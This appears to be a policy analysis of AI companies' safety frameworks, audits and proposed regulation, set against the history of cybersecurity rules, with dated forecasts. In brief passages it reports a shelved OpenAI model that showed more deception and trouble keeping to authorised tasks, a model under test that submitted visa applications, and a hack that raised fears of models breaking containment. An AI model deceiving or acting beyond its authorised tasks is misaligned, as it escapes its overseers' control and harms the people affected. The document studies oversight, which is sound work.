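Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That concern is sensible if rapid progress is the danger, but the information is also commercially valuable, which gave the company a second reason to withhold it. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

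Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project, went further than her colleagues. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote in a personal capacity that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

On 2 November, Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote in a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it announced in another filing that the company had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this, and waiting for test results could mean acting too late.

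Both statements can be true, since one describes a single model and the other the company's future progress. But Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the company's latest frontier model. The delay might last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The company's plans for the threshold did not require a delay, although the policy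 lets it pause whenever it sees fit.

Amodei now wants outsiders to have more power than his company, Anthropic, gives them in its framework. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws requiring risk assessments, audits and evaluators who work inside AI companies, along with limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

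### OpenAI's shelved model

On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The problems reportedly included more deception and difficulty keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

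The decision is good evidence that a company's own tests can lead it to hold back a product it wanted to sell. It is weaker evidence that companies keep their commitments, because OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and could have decided otherwise.

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to the news site Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. The shelved model supports that reply. But Robinson, unlike most of the company's other critics, had seen firsthand how it prepared its safety evidence.

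### Scores and a first complaint

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the public conduct of 16 companies against eight promises made to the US government in 2023. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI had the highest at 83 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

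These scores measure what companies disclosed. A company that protects its weights well but publishes nothing about those protections scores zero, though it may have good security reasons for not publishing. A company could also earn points by describing protections that do not work.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52 percent. The low scores show that the frameworks promise much less than the researchers thought necessary. They don't measure whether companies kept those promises, so a company could keep every one and still score badly.

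Neither study had the access inside the companies that METR had. Disclosure also gives critics more to criticise, so a company that publishes less might look better. Mowshowitz, who was at first sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports, wrote in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* that the 186-page August edition revealed alarming facts that the company did not have to disclose.

In February 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project made an early public accusation under SB 53, Fortune reported. It alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability "high", and the framework called for protection against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also work independently for long periods,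 which it believed this one could not.

If California's attorney general took up such a case, a court would have to interpret the sentence OpenAI wrote. OpenAI can make the next version clearer or looser.

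## What the security record predicts for AI safety frameworks

AI companies now make most of the choices that utilities, banks and hospitals made under the loosest security rules. How those organisations behaved is some evidence of how AI companies will behave.

Some of the forecasts can be checked within weeks. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 and agreed on deadlines in December. By 31 December each company is to form a team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire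 auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

The percentages in the table are rough judgements, based on what happened in the security cases and adjusted up or down for the evidence from AI.

| Prediction | Deadline | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least five of the six companies announce that they have hired an auditor | 31 January 2027 | 85% | Two or more have announced nothing |
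| Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI loosens a threshold, or a safeguard attached to it, within six months of announcing that a model has reached it | 31 December 2027 | 75% | None of them does |
| Most outside reviews of the six companies' safety work describe a gap that the company had not disclosed | Reviews published in 2027 | 80% | Half or fewer do, out of at least three reviews |
| No more than two of the six companies publish their auditor's full findings | 31 December 2027 | 75% | Three or more publish them |
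| A US state or Congress passes a law that requires AI developers to use a named technical safeguard | 31 December 2029 | 60% | None does |
| A US regulator that has to approve models before release misses its own deadline for at least a quarter of them | First year of any such scheme | 60% | It is late for fewer than a quarter |
| No published outside assessment puts a leading AI company above level 3 of RAND's five-level scale for protecting model weights | 31 December 2027 | 85% | One does |

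### Thresholds and what follows from crossing them

American utilities left 38 percent of their highest-voltage substations off their lists of critical assets. The simplest parallel prediction for AI, that companies will set their thresholds so high that few models cross them, has already failed. Anthropic activated its stricter protections in May 2025 and announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research. OpenAI rated a coding model's hacking ability "high".

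A utility avoided the security controls by leaving an asset off its list. AI companies have more often admitted that a model reached a threshold and then reduced the requirements that apply there. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month it first applied it. After a watchdog complained, OpenAI said it had meant one safeguard only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The prediction in the table is therefore about companies loosening their requirements.

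Companies sometimes loosen a requirement for good reasons, such as finding that a safeguard was useless. The prediction would still come true in that case, so confirming it would show that companies loosen requirements but not why.

The White House accord leaves the companies a similar choice. It does not yet define the "key areas" their new internal controls must monitor, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report based on Semafor's coverage. If nobody defines them by the end of January, each company will pick its own areas and write standards for them.

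### What outside reviewers will find and publish

Hiring an auditor is easy to do and easy to check. In the American health audits, organisations did best on similar duties, such as posting a privacy notice, and worst on reducing their security risks. The companies will therefore probably meet the hiring deadline, but that will be little evidence of how safe they are.

In every security regime that published outside assessors' findings, the assessors had found basic gaps. There is less evidence that firms had left those gaps out of their own reports. In AI, METR concluded that Anthropic's public report had understated how much the company's research was speeding up. Outsiders have also found ordinary security holes. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) describes a break-in under a bug-hunting programme, in which companies invite outsiders to look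 for flaws.

Anthropic's record also includes contrary evidence. Anthropic itself disclosed that its classifiers had a gap for eleven months, and METR agreed with its conclusion that catastrophic risk was low. Auditors hired by the companies may also be gentler than METR, because they will want to be hired again. If the new auditors report no gaps while unpaid evaluators keep finding them at the same companies, the auditors' leniency will be the more likely explanation.

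The public may never see most of these audits. APRA collected auditors' reports on the banks, insurers and pension funds it regulates, and published lists of common weaknesses but no failure rates. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But it let METR publish its criticisms, and competitors may feel pressure to do the same.

### Named safeguards, probably after an incident

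Regulators that start with flexible rules tend to add specific controls, but slowly. New York and APRA took about six years to set their new minimums, the FTC took 18, and HHS has still not finished after more than 20. At New York and APRA's pace, California's AI law would start requiring a specific safeguard in about 2032.

Lawmakers are moving faster on AI. On 6 July 2026, six months after California's law took effect, the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring large AI companies to write risk frameworks and undergo yearly independent audits (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). Illinois modelled its law on those of California and New York (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026), but California only asks companies to explain how they use outside assessors.

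An audit checks a company's work but does not itself protect anything, so Illinois has not yet fulfilled the prediction. A law would fulfil it by requiring a specific measure, such as a second authentication factor for everyone who can access a model's weights, or complete logs of what AI agents do inside a company. Duties to report, plan or be "safe" would not count.

New rules tend to come soon after incidents. The TSA issued its pipeline checklist about two months after the Colonial attack, and APRA set its minimum for pension funds within about three months of the thefts from members' accounts. The White House reacted just as quickly in October 2026. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) quotes a State Department spokesman as saying that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. This prompted the first action of the government's new AI task force. On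 9 October the administration ordered AI companies to report and fix security incidents. The order did not specify penalties, according to *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (AiSeek, 2026).

If a law that names a specific safeguard passes, there is perhaps a three-in-four chance that its sponsors will cite a particular incident from the previous year. A law whose sponsors cite only general progress in AI would be evidence against this prediction.

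The confidence is only 60 percent because politics could still delay all of this. New York's legislature dropped its ban on unreasonably risky models to get the governor's signature. In Congress, eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### The reviewers' workload

The chemical plants' security plans had a backlog of seven to nine years because there were more than 3,000 of them. By contrast, only twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). At the TSA's rate of 84 hours a year per pipeline operator, checking all twelve would take about 1,000 hours a year, which one official could manage.

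But an AI regulator would need far more than 84 hours per company. METR's assessment of Anthropic drew on information it received over about three months. Suppose six companies each release four major models a year, and each model takes four experts two months to review. The 24 reviews would take 192 person-months, or 16 experts working full time for a year. The TSA has more than twice that many people on pipeline security.

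The difficulty would be finding the right 16 people, because AI companies compete for the same experts and pay much more. A two-month review would also delay a very valuable product, so companies would press the regulator to hurry. An agency could meet its deadlines by doing shallow reviews, and the number of late decisions would then make the regime look better than it was.

### Where the comparison is weak

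Security regulators have decades of agreed controls to choose from, and frequent break-ins show which ones fail. Almost any expert would tell a bank to use multi-factor authentication, but no safeguard against a deceptive model has that much support. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a version of the 65-criterion scoring by Stelling and colleagues, suggests that companies can borrow some practices from other industries but may need methods that do not yet exist to measure and reduce the risks of advanced AI. Rules are therefore less likely to name a specific safeguard for alignment than for security.

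AI companies are also few, many people watch them, and anyone can read their frameworks. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework because it could compare the company's conduct with the text. Nobody outside the TSA and the operator could do that for a pipeline, because the TSA keeps pipeline plans secret. AI companies may therefore keep their written promises better than utilities did, or at least take more care over what they promise.

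Other differences make the outlook worse. A bank and its regulator both want to keep thieves out, and the bank can still sell its products while it improves its logins. A safety framework may require a company to hold back its product while competitors release theirs. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites an argument by Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, that the high cost of pausing gives companies a strong incentive to comply only superficially.

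Results are also harder to measure in AI safety. A bank eventually learns that its defences failed because money disappears, but an AI company whose model has caused no catastrophe cannot tell whether its safeguards worked or nobody seriously tried to get past them. Technology also changes faster than rules. Anthropic revised its framework several times in 2026, while New York took more than a year to consult on a single set of amendments.

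The worst harm from AI could come without a smaller warning first, but there have been some warnings. In July 2026, an OpenAI hack into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, raised fears about models breaking out of their test environments and renewed calls for regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment*). OpenAI tightened its safeguards the next month (Maundrill, 2026, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*).

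Companies and governments learn from these incidents about models that hack or exceed their instructions. They learn much less about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the first clear failure of that kind might be the catastrophe itself. A regulator that waits for an incident before naming safeguards, as most security regulators did, takes a much greater risk with biological weapons.

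### Model weights

The cybersecurity record applies almost directly to protecting model weights. Weights are files on computers, thieves would use the same methods to steal them as they use against a bank's systems, and many of the same controls apply.

RAND's scale ranks protection by the attackers it can stop. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal groups but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises the same report as placing both below level 3. The sources are anonymous,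 so the exact level is uncertain, but neither account puts either company near level 4.

The security record suggests that companies will stay there without outside pressure. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) notes that stronger protection could cost them a lot. They would also bear only part of the harm if a hostile government misused a stolen model. Pipeline operators face the same imbalance when they weigh the cost of a shutdown.

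Security gaps can exist even where a policy should apply. Attackers got into Change Healthcare through a portal that its parent company's login policy should have covered. To find such gaps, an assessor at an AI company should begin with a complete list of the places where copies of the model weights exist and the people who can reach them, because a written policy does not provide this information.

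Regulators could be more specific about protecting model weights than about other parts of AI safety, and could even set a measurable limit. Suppose a model's weights fill 1,000 gigabytes and a rule allows no more than 10 gigabytes a day to leave their network. A thief would need 100 days to copy all the weights over that network, which gives the company time to notice. An inspector could test the limit by trying to exceed it. The company would still need other controls, because a thief could compress the files or carry out a disk.

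It is too early for regulators to require newer controls. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a system from OPAQUE that would make stolen weights useless on other machines. The system's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips. A regulator that required it now could repeat New York's mistake with text messages.

Securing a model's weights also does not prevent distillation, in which a competitor collects the model's answers and trains its own model on them. US security agencies say Chinese AI companies are doing this to American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Encryption had a similar limit in hospitals, where it did little against intruders with stolen passwords.

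### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) is the most developed proposal for combining flexible and specific rules. Governments would begin with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators would urgently build up their own expertise and, along with independent third parties, closely monitor how companies apply the principles. Most requirements would become more specific as good practice emerged.

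How specific a requirement should be depends on four questions in their scheme:

- How well do people understand the risk?
- Is it clear what behaviour would reduce it?
- How important is it that companies know exactly where they stand?
- How closely do companies' interests match the public's?

Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to nine safety practices. They would keep the duty to have a safety framework abstract, because experts disagreed about which safeguards suit which capabilities. They would also keep the requirement to test for dangerous capabilities abstract, since each company knows best how to draw out what its own models can do. Duties to report information can be quite specific, because governments know what to ask for and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. They place security requirements between the two, because the details are complex but national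 security agencies have knowledge that regulators could use.

The security cases largely support this sorting. Regulators in several countries set exact deadlines for reporting incidents but let firms choose most of their controls. The control that regulators eventually named was one experts agreed on. New York, the FTC and APRA also moved from principles towards rules, as the proposal recommends.

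But a regulator that starts with principles may never turn them into rules. HHS published its flexible rule in 2003, audited few organisations, and has still not made encryption compulsory. A law that starts with principles would be safer if it set a date by which the regulator must decide which of them are ready to become rules.

One of the proposal's seven assumptions is that regulators can judge whether a company's practices are adequate more easily than they can write detailed rules. In security, whether they could depended on the requirement. An inspector can check a login in minutes, but a written plan can be harder to assess, and inspectors in American meat plants could not judge the quality of the safety plans there. An AI regulator may have the same trouble with a long risk report. Schuett and colleagues would give regulators investigative powers and possibly place regulatory staff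 inside the companies. Without these measures, their approach would leave companies to judge themselves.

They also describe the opposite sequence, in which US nuclear regulators began with concrete rules written by their own experts and later made them more flexible. Electricity regulators did much the same with security controls. Schuett and colleagues think this order could suit AI if adequate safeguards already existed, outsiders could invent new ones as well as the companies can, and legal certainty were a priority. These conditions still do not hold for most of AI safety, although adequate safeguards largely exist for the basic protection of model weights.

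### The case for flexibility

Anthropic defends flexible commitments partly by arguing that a careful company gains little by stopping alone. The American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can keep up.

The security record supports the worry that rules become outdated. The revised grid standards that accommodate virtualisation will become mandatory nearly four years after NERC asked for them. But pipeline operators' flexibility came with conditions that AI companies do not face. An operator must follow its plan, and the TSA can reject a change to it. An AI company in California can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons, and outsiders who see the change have no power under the transparency rules to stop it.

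Checking is also the weak point of self-regulation in *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI models in use. It rates 20 combinations of measures and conditions under industry self-regulation, and finds self-regulation the weakest of four scenarios. Self-regulation is the only scenario that blocks any measure outright, and the three measures it blocks all need a trusted third party to verify what companies say.

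Insurers could play that part. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) draws on nuclear power, where companies share the cost of accidents through mutual insurers and so have a reason to police each other. It proposes making insurance compulsory for AI developers, with the insurer acting as the industry's own regulator. The electricity case partly supports this proposal, because one careless utility endangers its neighbours, and self-regulation improved when FERC forced changes on NERC. But insurers use claims to learn which precautions work, and AI catastrophes are too rare to produce those claims. An insurer could still inspect companies, though it would have to rely on the same uncertain tests as everyone else.

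### The case for binding standards and licences

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups sent a letter asking the Senate to let the government, not companies, set binding safety standards. They also want compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. The security record supports the call for audits but offers less support for binding standards by themselves. Most businesses that Verizon assessed in 2019 did not fully comply with the payment card industry's list of security requirements, and the Defense Department's contractors often ignored theirs.

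*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a government hazard scale for AI, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level would have its own required safeguards, and independent examiners would work inside the companies. This resembles the switch from utilities' own lists to fixed impact tiers, one of the best-supported changes in the security record. But nobody can measure a model's danger nearly as well as a substation's voltage. The proposal would give agencies six months to publish the scale, whereas NERC needed almost two years from its 2009 warning to propose criteria based on voltage and megawatts.

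*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company releases an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations to do the testing, which would ease the shortage of government experts. But if companies choose who tests them, this would raise the same doubts that APRA's auditors did.

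The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and officials could limit how fast a company's models improve. Of the three bills, it would do the most to correct the weak checking that caused most failures in the security regimes, but it would also need the most experts.

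Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. The TSA wrote its pipeline checklist in about two months and then received more than 380 requests for alternatives, which is a reason not to go much faster. The bill's emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately, so the government could act on a clear danger while it worked out the standards. But to recognise the danger, it would depend at first on what the companies chose to show it.
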